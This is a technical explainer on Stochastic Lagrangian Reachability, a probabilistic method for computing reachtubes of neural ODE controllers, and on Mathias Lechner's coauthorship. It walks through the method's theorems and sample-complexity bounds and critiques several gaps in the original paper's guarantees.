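# Mathias Lechner and Stochastic Lagrangian Reachability for Verifying Neural ODEs

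## What problem did the paper set out to solve, and what was Lechner's part?

Stochastic Lagrangian Reachability (SLR) is a method for calculating which states a system run by a neural network can reach. The user supplies the system's equations and a ball of possible starting states. For each of a series of times, SLR returns a region that contains every state the system can then be in, with a stated probability of being right. Gruenbacher, Hasani and colleagues (2020) developed it for neural ordinary differential equations, a class of networks that run in continuous time, in *On the Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees*. The paper is purely theoretical and appeared at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2021. When the group implemented the method, it was too slow, so they reworked it into a practical tool, GoTube. Mathias Lechner, now chief technology officer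 of Liquid AI, is the third of the paper's six authors.

### Neural ODEs and the states they can reach

Most neural networks pass their input through a fixed number of layers. In a residual network, a common design, each layer adds a correction to the list of numbers it receives. Chen, Rubanova, Bettencourt and Duvenaud proposed in 2018 to let the layers become infinitely many and the corrections infinitely small. The result is a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE), also known as a continuous-depth model. Its hidden state x changes smoothly over time, and a neural network f with trained parameters θ computes the rate of change:

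dx/dt = f(x, θ), starting from x(0) = x₀

A numerical solver then follows x forward to whatever time the user wants.

Suppose such a neural ODE controls a cart with a pole hinged to it at the foot, pushing the cart left and right to keep the pole up. The physics and the controller together form one system of differential equations, whose state consists of four numbers describing the cart and pole plus the network's hidden state. The unsafe region consists of all states in which the pole leans too far. Because sensors are imperfect, the operator knows only that the starting state lies somewhere in a small ball around the measured value x₀. The verification problem is to determine whether any starting state in that ball leads to the unsafe region.

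The flow, written χ, maps a starting state to the state reached at a given time. It bends and stretches the ball of starting states into a set that usually cannot be written down exactly, because nonlinear equations rarely have a solution formula. Verifiers therefore enclose the set in a simple shape such as a box or an ellipsoid. A reachset is such an enclosure for one time, and a reachtube is the series of reachsets at successive times. An enclosure is conservative if it contains every reachable state.

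Gruenbacher and colleagues define the reachtube at separate time points, so if a conservative tube stays clear of the unsafe region, the controller is safe at each of those times. A pole that tips too far and recovers between two of them would go unnoticed unless a further argument covers the gap. If the tube touches the unsafe region, a real trajectory may go there, or the tube may just be too loose. With a loose enough tube, no controller could be verified as safe, which is why so much of the work in this field goes into making tubes tighter.

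Simulation alone can't prove where every trajectory from the ball will go, because running the solver from a thousand starting states leaves infinitely many others untested. If two neighbouring samples start 0.01 apart, a start between them lies within 0.005 of one of the two. If the flow can stretch distances 50-fold, that start may finish up to 0.25 away from the nearest simulated trajectory. Without some limit on the stretching, it may finish anywhere. Denser sampling soon becomes impractical, because a grid with ten points per axis has 10¹² points in twelve dimensions. Samples can become a proof when combined with a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much a map can stretch the distance between two points.

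### The wrapping effect

The traditional method of proof is interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of numbers. For example, [1, 2] + [3, 5] = [4, 7]. The resulting range is guaranteed to contain the true value. In several dimensions, the ranges form a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes, and a verifier can use the equations to compute the box at each time step from the previous one.

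The problem occurs even in a system that only rotates. Suppose a square of side 1 turns by 45 degrees per step. After one step the true set is the same square standing on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it has side √2, about 1.41. The next step turns that whole box, including the corners that no trajectory reaches, and the upright box around the result has side 2. After eight steps the true set is back where it began, but the box's side has grown 16-fold and its area 256-fold. Shorter steps make the growth worse, and boxing the square after every degree of the same full turn inflates the side about 480-fold.

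This growth is called the wrapping effect, and it compounds as long as each enclosure is the input to the next. Two established tools, CAPD and Flow\*, slow the growth but don't stop it. CAPD, a library for rigorous numerical computation, uses Rudolf Lohner's method, which rotates the box's axes with the set. Flow\* represents the set with polynomials and a small interval for the remainder.

### The deterministic predecessors, LRT and LRT-NG

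Cyranka, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Lagrangian Reachability*, borrowed an idea from continuum mechanics. Their algorithm, LRT, treats the ball of starting states as a lump of material and asks how far the flow can stretch it. The central quantity is the deformation gradient F, the matrix showing how a small change in the starting state changes the state at a later time. F obeys a differential equation of its own,

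dF/dt = (∂f/∂x) F, starting from the identity matrix,

so a solver can compute it alongside the trajectory. If Λ is at least as large as the norm of F at every point of a starting ball with radius δ₀, then no trajectory from that ball can end up further than Λδ₀ from the central one.

In outline, each time step of LRT begins by integrating the centre of the ball with guaranteed error bounds. The algorithm then chooses a norm, which determines the shape of an ellipsoid. It puts a box around the current ball and passes it to CAPD, which returns an interval matrix containing every possible value of F. From that matrix it computes Λ, multiplies the radius by Λ, and repeats the process from the new ball. Cyranka and colleagues prove that the output is conservative if CAPD's enclosures are.

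Some wrapping remains, as they point out, because LRT has to enclose its ellipsoid in a box for CAPD. With one norm from their experiments, an ellipse of area 0.48 needs an upright box of area 1.08, while a box aligned with the ellipse's axes would have an area of only 0.61. Even so, LRT finished with tighter enclosures than CAPD and Flow\* on all eight benchmarks except the chaotic Lorenz system, where CAPD did better. LRT ran about ten times slower than CAPD. None of the benchmarks included a neural network.

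Gruenbacher, Cyranka and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Reachtubes*, rebuilt the method as LRT-NG, for "The Next Generation". The main change was in how the method chooses the ellipsoid's shape. Earlier versions picked the norm that made Λ small, which the LRT-NG team came to regard as "a correct result for the wrong optimization problem", because users want a small volume. LRT-NG measures distance after undoing the deformation at the centre. If the starting set is an ordinary ball, the distance of a state y from the centre c becomes the length of F⁻¹(y − c). With this measure, a flow that deformed the whole ball uniformly would leave its radius unchanged, so the radius grows only because F varies across the ball and because intervals are wide. The team proves that, if F at the centre is taken as representative, no other ellipsoid has a smaller volume.

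LRT-NG also computes an ordinary ball around the reachable states and keeps only its overlap with the ellipsoid. Both shapes contain every reachable state, so the overlap does too. LRT carried the centre forward as a box that slowly grew. LRT-NG instead restarts from the midpoint at each step and adds the possible error to the radius.

These changes let LRT-NG handle small neural ODEs. On a version of the pole and cart with twelve state variables, it built a tube up to time 1, while CAPD and Flow\* got no further than 0.135. With a second controller, a liquid time-constant network (a kind of neural ODE that Lechner had helped to invent), LRT-NG got as far as 0.57. The advance was real but modest, since the starting radius was only 10⁻⁴ in each dimension and reaching time 1 took 100,000 steps. Gruenbacher and colleagues concede at the end of the LRT-NG paper that conservative methods still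 struggle with high-dimensional, stiff systems over long horizons, and they suggest exploring stochastic methods.

### What SLR kept and what it gave up

SLR carries out that exploration. LRT and LRT-NG are deterministic, so if the code is correct, the enclosure contains every reachable state. SLR's enclosure does so with probability at least 1 − γ, where the user chooses the failure probability γ. The guarantee is probabilistic because the algorithm draws starting states at random. The controller follows fixed equations, so γ = 0.05 does not mean that one start in twenty is dangerous.

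The new method, SLR, keeps LRT-NG's central trajectory, deformation gradient and volume-minimising ellipsoid, but drops its chain of enclosures. For each time, SLR searches for the largest distance d between the central trajectory and any other trajectory that starts in the original ball, and uses that distance as the radius. Because every search starts from the original ball, an overestimate at one time can't affect the next, and separate machines can work on different times in parallel. SLR still uses interval arithmetic, but only to bound how much the flow stretches distances near a sampled point. It computes the centre by ordinary numerical integration, without LRT-NG's rigorous error bounds.

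Gruenbacher and colleagues did not have to give up certainty just to escape the wrapping effect. Their survey of related methods lists eleven deterministic techniques and marks four as free of it. Their case for SLR rests more on neural ODEs, to which, they write, nobody had successfully applied any available tool. That claim is hard to reconcile with LRT-NG, which several of them had just run on two neural ODE controllers. It would be fairer to say that no tool had handled a neural ODE of realistic size. The paper had no experiments, so it could only argue that SLR would.

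### Lechner's part

Lechner is third of six authors on both LRT-NG and SLR, and second of seven on GoTube. He had no part in the 2017 LRT paper. Sophie Gruenbacher, then at the Vienna University of Technology (TU Wien), is first author of all three papers he co-wrote. Her dissertation, *Robustness analysis of continuous-depth neural networks* (Neubauer, 2023, under her later surname), presents LRT-NG, the theoretical framework and GoTube as its results. The 2020 papers use "we" throughout, so crediting Lechner with any one theorem or algorithm would be guesswork.

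At the time he was a doctoral student of Thomas Henzinger at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (IST Austria), which he had joined in 2018 after two degrees at TU Wien. His thesis, *Learning Verifiable Representations* (Lechner, 2022), lists the three reachability papers among "loosely connected works" that form no part of it, but it does explain why he wanted verified networks. Millions of parameters determine what a network does, so nobody can audit it like ordinary code. Tiny changes to the input can also flip its decision. For example, a robot's gesture classifier labelled an image "stop" with 98.7% confidence and a barely altered copy "speed up" with 99.9%. Networks also learn flaws in their training data, so one that has only seen cows on grass may fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Testing on held-out examples doesn't catch this fault if those examples share the same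 bias.

A reachtube covers a finite stretch of time. For controllers, the thesis instead describes how Lechner trained a second network to divide the states into two groups so that the system can never pass from the safe group to the other, which guarantees safety for all time. He also counted the certainty of this guarantee as an advantage. The networks he was studying have random weights, and existing methods for them relied on sampling and gave "only statistical guarantees". SLR and GoTube address another kind of network, but their guarantees are statistical too.

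Lechner wrote that practical use of verification "remains sparse" and that faster computers would not change that, because the networks in use grow as well. He expected verification to stay "a pure research area without much practical significance" unless researchers found methods that scale and ways to train networks that are both accurate and robust.

He has since moved towards building models. Liquid AI lists him as co-founder and chief technology officer, and as a research affiliate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he works with Daniela Rus. Despite the company's name, its language models don't descend from liquid time-constant networks and aren't neural ODEs. The models in the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) are fixed stacks of layers. Most are short convolutions, which mix each token with its close neighbours, and the rest are attention layers, which draw on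 tokens further back. The developers found no need to add state-space layers, the usual option most closely related to differential equations. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) describes the next generation, which has 13 convolution layers and 11 attention layers. SLR and GoTube don't apply to either generation because no differential equation governs the hidden state.

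## How does Stochastic Lagrangian Reachability build a reachtube?

For each time t, SLR has to find one number, the radius of the enclosure. Let

d(x) = ‖χ(x) − χ(x₀)‖

be the distance at time t between the trajectory that started at x and the central one. The smallest radius that encloses every reachable state is m\*, the largest value of d over the initial ball. Gruenbacher and colleagues thus turn reachability into a problem of global optimisation, which amounts to finding the highest point of a landscape that may have many hills. One run of the solver gives the height at one point, but no formula gives the height of the summit. SLR therefore looks for a number that is at least m\* with probability 1 − γ or more. (The 2021 paper minimises −d, which comes to the same thing.)

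Each search starts from the original ball and reuses no earlier samples, so errors in the radius do not accumulate. The solver's small errors still build up along each trajectory.

### Why the surface is enough

The search only needs to cover the surface of the ball. Gruenbacher and colleagues require f to be Lipschitz-continuous, so two trajectories can't meet. They also require that no trajectory grow to infinity in finite time, as the solution of dx/dt = x² does when it starts from 1. Under these conditions the flow is a homeomorphism, meaning a continuous map with a continuous inverse. *Augmented Neural ODEs* (Dupont, Doucet and Teh, 2019) proves this for neural ODEs.

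A homeomorphism maps the boundary of a set onto the boundary of its image. The state in the image furthest from the centre must lie on the image's boundary, because from any interior state one could move slightly further from the centre and stay inside the image. The furthest state therefore started on the surface of the initial ball. *Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis* (2022) describes a verifier for differential equations that predates SLR and also followed only the boundary.

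Restricting the search to the surface removes only one dimension, so a twelve-dimensional ball still leaves eleven to search. But it makes the search easier to set up, because n − 1 angles φ describe every point on the surface of an n-dimensional ball. An optimiser can change these angles freely without leaving the surface.

### The search loop

SLR keeps a list of the points it has visited, the sample maximum m̄ (the largest distance found so far) and a set of safety regions. A safety region is a patch of the surface on which d provably stays below μm̄, where μ is the tightness factor, for example 1.1. For each time, the loop runs as follows:

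1. Draw a point x uniformly from the surface and run the solver to get d(x).
2. If x lies outside all the safety regions, climb from it by gradient steps until d has almost stopped rising, and add the end point to the list. If x lies inside a region, skip the climb.
3. If the new distance is larger than m̄, update m̄ and recompute every safety region. Otherwise, just add a region around the new point.
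4. Compute the confidence from the sizes of the regions around the randomly drawn points. Stop if it has reached 1 − γ, and otherwise go back to step 1.

The radius of the enclosure is then μm̄. The paper's pseudocode returns m̄ without the factor μ, which must be a mistake, because the safety regions only show that distances stay below μm̄ and the paper's text uses μm̄ as the radius.

Step 2 skips the climb inside a safety region because no distance there exceeds μm̄, which the enclosure already allows for. The idea comes from tabu search, a family of optimisation methods that avoid places they have already explored. The distance at a point in a safety region may still exceed m̄ by a factor of up to μ, so SLR compares it with m̄.

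The guarantee holds even if the climb is imprecise. Wherever the climb ends, the distance there is that of a trajectory starting in the ball, so m̄ never exceeds m\*. A poor climb leaves m̄ lower than it could have been, and the search takes longer.

In step 1, the pseudocode draws a vector of angles, but drawing each angle evenly doesn't spread the points evenly over the surface in three or more dimensions. The points crowd around the poles, as they would on a globe if latitudes were picked evenly. With twelve state variables, the last two coordinates contain a product of ten sines, which is typically around a thousandth for evenly drawn angles. Most samples would hardly vary in those coordinates, and the gradient with respect to the last angle would nearly vanish. Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues (2022) report in *GoTube* that inefficient sampling and vanishing gradients were the first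 problems they met when they implemented SLR. They don't give the cause, but the angles are a plausible one. The usual way to sample the surface evenly is to draw a vector of independent normal random numbers and scale it to the ball's radius.

The user can also run the search in stages. A large μ makes the safety regions big, so the search ends early but gives a loose enclosure. If that enclosure stays clear of the unsafe region, no further search is needed for that time point. If it doesn't, Gruenbacher and colleagues suggest lowering μ, which shrinks the regions, and continuing the search until the confidence is back at 1 − γ.

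### How large a safety region can be

Suppose SLR has visited x and found the distance d(x). How far from x can a point y be before d(y) might exceed μm̄?

By the triangle inequality, d(y) and d(x) differ by at most the distance between the two trajectories at time t. If λ is a Lipschitz constant for the flow near x, that distance is at most λ‖y − x‖. Hence

d(y) ≤ d(x) + λ‖y − x‖.

The right-hand side stays at or below μm̄ as long as y is no further from x than

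r = (μm̄ − d(x)) / λ.

This is the paper's Theorem 1. The safety region around x is a spherical cap, the part of the surface within distance r of x. Points where d is small get large caps because d can increase more before it reaches μm̄, while a point at the sample maximum gets a radius of only (μ − 1)m̄/λ. That radius is zero when μ = 1, so in practice μ has to be above 1, although the theorem also allows μ = 1.

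SLR spends time on climbing because raising m̄ enlarges every cap, including those around points visited long before. By the formula, when m̄ rises by some amount, each cap's radius grows by μ/λ times that amount.

To find λ, SLR needs the largest norm of the deformation gradient F over the neighbourhood of x. Knowing F at x alone isn't enough, because a point nearby may stretch more. SLR therefore integrates the equation for F in interval arithmetic, with a range of starting states as input. A neural network's contribution to the equation depends on the slopes of its units. If a tanh unit's input can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, its slope can lie anywhere between 0.42 and 1, and that range feeds into the entries of F. The result is an interval matrix that contains every possible F, and an upper bound on the largest singular value of the matrices in it serves as λ. (The largest singular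 value of a matrix is the most by which it stretches any vector.)

The size of the cap depends on λ, which in turn depends on the area it has to cover. The paper's algorithm therefore starts with the whole initial ball, computes λ and r, and then tries a smaller area whose radius is midway between the old one and r. It repeats this until the area is only slightly larger than the cap. A smaller area usually has a smaller λ, which allows a larger cap, but each attempt requires another interval integration. Gruenbacher and colleagues expect that computing λ once for the whole ball and using it everywhere will be faster for some neural ODEs. With a single λ, updating a cap after m̄ rises takes one subtraction and one division.

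Theorem 1 needs a small repair because it takes λ over an area that may be only a patch of the ball's surface, while its proof compares x and y along the line segment between them, which runs through the ball's interior. An implementation that encloses the patch in a box before computing λ avoids this problem, because a box that contains two points also contains the segment between them.

SLR's interval calculation still runs from time 0 to time t, and its ranges can widen at every step, as they do in LRT-NG. The paper states that SLR avoids the wrapping effect because it uses intervals only locally, but "locally" refers to the starting states. If the widening makes λ ten times too large, LRT-NG's enclosure becomes ten times too wide, whereas in SLR every cap's radius becomes ten times too small. SLR's tube therefore stays just as tight, but the search needs many more samples. GoTube's developers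 later identified this interval calculation as one of the main reasons why SLR was too slow.

### The gradient without a backward pass

To climb, SLR needs to know how d changes with the angles φ. The chain rule splits this gradient into a product of three parts:

∂d/∂φ = uᵀ · F · ∂x/∂φ

The expression is easiest to read from right to left. Changing an angle moves the starting point along the surface, by ∂x/∂φ. The deformation gradient F converts that movement into a movement of the state at time t. The unit vector u points from the central trajectory to the sampled one. Multiplying by uᵀ therefore keeps only the part of the movement that leads away from the centre.

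The vector u and the matrix ∂x/∂φ come from simple formulas. F comes from the variational equation, dF/dt = (∂f/∂x) F, which LRT also uses. This equation follows from differentiating the neural ODE with respect to its starting state, swapping the order of the two derivatives and applying the chain rule. The solver has to evaluate ∂f/∂x at the trajectory's current state. If it solves for x and F together, it has that state at every step, and at time t it has everything needed to compute the gradient.

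The standard way to train a neural ODE is the adjoint method, which Chen and colleagues use in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2018). It solves the equation forward, then runs a second, enlarged system backward in time to collect the gradient. Gruenbacher and colleagues argue that SLR cuts the runtime of the optimisation by 50% because it leaves out the backward pass, but they took no measurements to support the figure.

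The argument is based on the number of passes and leaves out how much work each one takes. F has n² entries, so the forward pass has to solve n + n² equations instead of n. *The Discrete Adjoint Method* (2020) estimates the work as N + NK for forward differentiation and 2N + K for the adjoint method, where N is the number of state variables and K the number of parameters. In SLR the parameters are the coordinates of the starting state, so K equals N. Both estimates are 6 for two state variables, but for the pole-and-cart system, which has twelve, they are 156 for the forward method and 36 for the adjoint method. These figures are only a rough guide to running time, since graphics processors handle matrices efficiently, but for larger systems the backward pass that SLR omits would probably have taken less computation.

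*Differentiable astrophysics at scale* (2026) gives similar advice. Its forward method takes about 1 + m times as much computation as a plain solve for m parameters, and suits problems with few parameters and many outputs. SLR's climb has a single output, the distance d, which favours the adjoint method. Stiff systems, in which some variables change much faster than others, need solvers whose computation grows with the cube of the number of equations. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) warns that this can make forward differentiation unfeasible.

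Forward differentiation doesn't require storing or recomputing anything for a backward pass. But the paper's description of it as novel is generous. The same review calls it the forward sensitivity equation and says that most sensitivity analysis software includes it.

### A worked example

Consider a system with two state variables that don't interact:

dx₁/dt = x₁ and dx₂/dt = −x₂

The initial ball is a disc of radius 0.1 around the origin, the time is 1 and μ is 1.1. Distances are Euclidean. By then, the flow has multiplied x₁ by e ≈ 2.718 and divided x₂ by e. The disc has become an ellipse that reaches 0.272 from the centre along the x₁ axis and 0.037 along the x₂ axis. F is the same everywhere, with e and 1/e ≈ 0.368 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so λ is exactly e.

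Suppose the first random point lies on the circle at 45 degrees. It starts at (0.0707, 0.0707) and ends at (0.192, 0.026), so its distance is 0.194. If SLR computed a safety region now, with m̄ = 0.194, the region's radius would be (0.2134 − 0.1940)/2.718 ≈ 0.0071.

SLR climbs first. The gradient at 45 degrees is −0.187 per radian, so the distance grows as the angle shrinks. With a step size of 1, the next two points lie at 34 and 26 degrees and have distances of 0.226 and 0.245. The climb converges to 0 degrees, where the distance is 0.272. The sample maximum is now 0.272, μm̄ is 0.299, and the radius of the region at 45 degrees becomes

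r = (0.299 − 0.194) / 2.718 ≈ 0.0386,

more than five times what it was before the climb. The region at the summit has a radius of (0.299 − 0.272)/2.718 ≈ 0.0100. The table adds a point at 90 degrees, where the flow squeezes the disc most.

| Position of the sample | Distance at time 1 | Safety radius | Arc covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.272 | 0.0100 | 11° |
| 45° | 0.194 | 0.0386 | 45° |
| 90° | 0.037 | 0.0965 | 115° |

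A single sample near 90 degrees rules out almost a third of the circle, while one at the maximum rules out about 3%. The search finds the true maximum after one climb, but it must keep sampling until the confidence reaches 1 − γ.

The resulting enclosure is safe but has about nine times the area of the true reachable set. It is a circle of radius 0.299 with an area of 0.281, while the set has an area of 0.031.

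The published version of SLR avoids this waste by using LRT-NG's ellipsoidal metric, ‖F⁻¹(y − c)‖. Because the example is linear, F⁻¹ cancels the flow completely, so every point that started on the circle, 0.1 from the centre, is still 0.1 from the centre in this metric at time 1. The set of states within that distance is exactly the reachable ellipse.

The first sample therefore gives the true maximum without any local search. Multiplying that maximum by μ gives an enclosing ellipse 10% longer and wider than the true one. Its area is 0.038, compared with 0.281 for the circle.

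The new metric does not make the search easier. It changes the Lipschitz constant to the norm of F⁻¹F, which is 1, so every safety region has a radius of (0.11 − 0.10)/1 = 0.01. That was the smallest radius anywhere on the circle under the Euclidean metric. The larger regions surrounded points with smaller distances, but all distances are now equal, so each sample covers only 3% of the circle. In a nonlinear system, F varies across the ball, so F⁻¹ at the centre cancels the flow only approximately. The distances therefore still vary, and SLR has to search for the largest.

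## What does the probabilistic guarantee promise, and what does it cost?

When the search for one time point ends, SLR returns the radius μm̄. The guarantee is

Pr(μm̄ ≥ m\*) ≥ 1 − γ,

where m\* is the true maximum distance. Only the algorithm's draws are random, so m\* is a fixed number, and any finished run has either enclosed every reachable state or missed some. If a user repeated the search many times with fresh random points and γ = 0.05, at most one run in twenty should return too small a radius.

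The upper bound on the radius is certain, because m̄ never exceeds m\* and so μm̄ never exceeds μm\*. At μ = 1.1, the radius is at most 10% too large, but in twelve dimensions a 10% larger radius means 3.1 times the volume.

Many other sampling methods give a weaker guarantee, such as that at most 5% of starting states lead outside the enclosure. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out that such guarantees don't ensure that the estimate recovers the actual reachable set. SLR's guarantee covers all starting states at once, including a rare one that leads to an accident.

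### The proof

Let x\* be the point on the surface of the initial ball whose trajectory ends furthest from the centre. If x\* lies in a safety region, then m\* is at most μm̄ and the enclosure is valid. The probability that the enclosure is valid is therefore at least the probability that some safety region contains x\*.

If a random point x is drawn uniformly from the surface, it falls within distance r of x\* with probability p(r), the share of the surface that a cap of radius r covers. With N independent draws and the same r for each, the probability that none falls within distance r of x\* is (1 − p(r))ᴺ.

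The safety regions have different radii, so Gruenbacher and colleagues look for a value that none of them can fall below. The radius around x is (μm̄ − d(x))/λ. Since d(x) is at most m̄, this is at least (μ − 1)m̄/λ. The sample maximum never falls during the search, so m̄ is at least d(x₁), the distance at the first random point. Every region therefore has at least the radius

r_min = (μ − 1) d(x₁) / λ,

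where λ is now a Lipschitz constant for the whole ball. It follows that

Pr(μm̄ ≥ m\*) ≥ 1 − (1 − p(r_min))ᴺ,

and the right-hand side approaches 1 as N grows. This is Theorem 2. Gruenbacher and colleagues read it as proof that SLR converges to the smallest ellipsoid around the reachable set, which is too generous. The radius ends up between m\* and μm\*, and the central trajectory fixes the ellipsoid's centre and shape in advance, so an ellipsoid with a different shape could be smaller.

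Theorem 3 turns the same inequality into a number of samples. Setting (1 − p)ᴺ equal to γ gives

N = ln γ / ln(1 − p).

To get a value for p, the paper replaces the curved cap with a flat disc of slightly smaller radius ρ = r_min √(1 − r_min²/4δ₀²), where δ₀ is the radius of the initial ball. The disc has less area than the cap, so for n state variables

p ≥ (1 / 2√π) · Γ(n/2) / Γ((n+1)/2) · (ρ/δ₀)ⁿ⁻¹.

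Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

In the two-dimensional example, where the flow stretches a disc of radius 0.1 into an ellipse, the first random point had a distance of 0.194 and λ was 2.718. With μ = 1.1, r_min is 0.0071. For n = 2, the formula reduces to ρ/(πδ₀), which is 0.0227, so γ = 0.05 requires 131 samples.

### Confidence is cheap and dimensions are expensive

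The table gives the sufficient number of samples for one time point when ρ is a tenth of the ball's radius.

| State variables | γ = 0.05 | γ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93 | 214 |
| 4 | 14,100 | 32,500 |
| 12 | 2.5 × 10¹² | 5.9 × 10¹² |
| 16 | 3.0 × 10¹⁶ | 6.8 × 10¹⁶ |

Cutting the failure probability γ from 0.05 to 0.001 takes only 2.3 times as many samples, because the number of samples is proportional to −ln γ. Doubling the number of samples squares the failure probability. The same logarithm appears in the general theory of random search, where *Improving exploration strategies in large dimensions and rate of convergence* (2022) gives −ln γ as about 4.6 for γ = 0.01.

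The number of trajectories needed grows exponentially with the dimension. At a million trajectories a second, a system with twelve state variables would take a month, and one with sixteen would take more than 900 years. These times are close to the shortest the formula can give at μ = 1.1, because no trajectory can end further than λδ₀ from the central one. That means d(x₁) is at most λδ₀ and r_min is at most (μ − 1)δ₀, a tenth of the ball's radius. If interval arithmetic overestimates λ tenfold, the number of trajectories needed in twelve dimensions rises by a factor of about 10¹¹.

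A larger μ greatly reduces the number of samples required. With μ = 1.5, the best case for twelve variables drops to about 74,000 samples, but the enclosure can then have 130 times the necessary volume.

Gruenbacher and colleagues concede that the running time grows exponentially with the dimension, and call a better convergence rate an important goal for future work. The rate in their summary of results is even worse than the exact formula, with an exponent of 2n instead of n − 1. It is a valid upper limit, but for sixteen variables and caps of size 0.1 it gives 10³² instead of 10¹⁵.

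The formula gives a number of samples that is always enough, though an easy problem may need far fewer. Running a local search from each sample helps if the function has a few broad peaks, but it doesn't remove the dependence on dimension. *Why does Monte Carlo fail to work properly in high-dimensional optimization problems?* (2016) describes a simple function on a ball with just two optima, one twice as good as the other. In fifteen dimensions, a local search from a random start finds the better one with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵.

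Other sampling-based methods also have exponential complexity. *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) cites an earlier lower bound for methods that reconstruct a reachable set from the end points of trajectories. The bound contains the factor (e^(LT))^n, where L is a Lipschitz constant for the differential equation and T is the time horizon. Reconstructing the whole set is harder than finding one radius, so the bound doesn't apply directly to SLR, but it suggests that an efficient general method is unlikely.

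### Small repairs, and the step from one time to the whole tube

The rest of the argument needs repairs that the 2021 paper doesn't discuss. Both theorems allow μ = 1, but r_min is then zero and the proof gives no confidence however many samples SLR draws. The search would have to hit the exact maximum, which random sampling almost never does. The paper's pseudocode has the same problem because it returns the radius m̄ without multiplying it by μ. In GoTube, Gruenbacher and colleagues require μ > 1 and return μm̄.

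A more serious problem is that the theorems apply γ to only one time point, yet Gruenbacher and colleagues write that the guarantee "holds also for the whole Reachtube", on the grounds that a reachtube is a series of reachsets. That doesn't follow, because SLR draws fresh points for each time and the searches therefore fail independently. If each of 100 reachsets is valid with a probability of exactly 95%, all of them are valid with a probability of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The true probability may be much higher because the bound for each step is cautious, but the proof doesn't establish this.

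Allowing each of 100 steps a failure probability of γ/100 gives the whole tube a confidence of 1 − γ, because the probability that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the steps' failure probabilities, whether or not the steps are independent. At γ = 0.05, this takes ln 0.0005 / ln 0.05, or about 2.5, times as many samples as allowing γ at each step.

In GoTube's instructions, Gruenbacher and colleagues also apply a per-step confidence level to the whole tube. They give a command that builds a reachset every 0.02 seconds for one second, with γ = 0.05, and call the result a "95% confidence reachtube". The tube has fifty reachsets, so under the per-step theorem each would need γ = 0.001 to justify that description.

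### Can the search stop too early?

SLR doesn't wait for the number of samples in Theorem 3. After each draw it recomputes the confidence as

1 − (1 − p(r₁)) (1 − p(r₂)) … (1 − p(r_N)),

where rᵢ is the current radius of the safety region around the i-th random point. In the two-dimensional example this reaches 95% after about 20 samples, compared with the 131 of the worst-case formula.

The product would be correct if the radii were fixed before the draws, but each radius depends on where its point fell. Points with a small distance get large regions, and they tend to lie far from x\*. In the example, the region around the point at 90 degrees covers almost a third of the circle, so the formula gives it almost a one-in-three chance of containing x\*. Its real chance is zero, because the region extends only 58 degrees to either side and the furthest trajectories start at 0 and 180 degrees.

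This does no harm in the example, where the first climb finds the maximum, but it can when the maximum is harder to find. Suppose the distance is 0.1 around most of the circle, 1.0 on a plateau covering a tenth of it, and 1.2 at the tip of one narrow spike. The spike is as steep as λ allows, so the distance falls by 1.0 over 1% of the circumference. Once a sample lands on the plateau, μm̄ is 1.1, which is too small to enclose the state at the tip.

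Each sample at distance 0.1 now has a region that extends 1% of the circumference to either side, and the formula assigns that region a 2% chance of containing the tip. If the climbs gain nothing, which the proof allows for, the search succeeds only when a sample lands on the 0.22% of the circle near the tip where the distance is at least 1.2/1.1, or about 1.09. After about 160 samples, the computed confidence reaches 95%, but the real chance of success is about 30%.

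Perfect climbing lowers the failure rate, but by a rough calculation the search still fails about one time in ten, twice as often as the guarantee allows. This is because SLR skips the climb for points inside a safety region, and these regions soon cover the lower slopes of the spike.

The worst-case sample count is still valid because r_min doesn't depend on where the later points fall. If any of them lands within r_min of x\*, its region contains x\*. (The first point sets r_min, so strictly it shouldn't count, and one extra sample is needed to replace it.) However, the count can be very high. In the spike example, the first point probably has a distance of 0.1, and the formula then gives about 15,000 samples.

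A repair that takes less computation is to assign every random point the same radius, (μ − 1)m̄/λ, which is the smallest that any region can currently have. Suppose the search then stops with too small a radius, so that m\* > μm̄. No sample can have landed within R = (m\* − m\*/μ)/λ of x\*, because the distance there is at least m\*/μ, which would have made μm̄ at least m\*. The assigned radius is smaller than R, so the search has drawn at least as many samples as it takes to hit a cap of radius R with probability 1 − γ. The chance that all of them missed the cap around x\* is therefore at most γ. This rule needs about 93 samples in the two-dimensional example and 1,500 in the spike example.

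*A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* (2021) also uses a radius that doesn't depend on individual results. Its guarantee depends on the probability of sampling within ε/(2L) of any given boundary point, where ε is the tolerance and L is a Lipschitz constant.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof requires λ to be a true upper bound and the random points to be uniformly distributed over the surface. Interval arithmetic gives such a bound, but *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* notes that estimates from samples generally don't. The pseudocode draws the angles uniformly, which does not spread the points evenly over the surface. Samples may therefore be rare near x\*, in which case p(r) overstates the chance of one landing close to it.

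SLR also lacks LRT-NG's proved bounds on numerical error. An ordinary solver estimates its error and adjusts the step size, but it doesn't prove a limit on the final error. The 1 − γ probability therefore applies to the computed trajectories, which can differ from the exact ones. The difference may be negligible for a stable system, but small errors grow quickly in a chaotic one.

The guarantee also does not cover the times between reachsets. A verifier could close this gap using a limit on how fast the state can move, but SLR does not do this. If the speed never exceeds v and the reachsets are Δt apart, every state in between lies within vΔt/2 of a state at the nearer reachset time, so enlarging each reachset by that amount would cover the gap.

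### In what sense is the problem "decidable"?

Theorem 3 shows that, for μ > 1 and a finite λ, a finite number of samples is enough to construct an ellipsoid around the reachable set with probabilistic guarantees. In their introduction, Gruenbacher and colleagues conclude from this that the construction is "decidable". In computer science, a yes-or-no question is decidable if some algorithm always halts with the right answer, but constructing an ellipsoid isn't a yes-or-no question. Later in the paper, they say only that the problem "is able to terminate".

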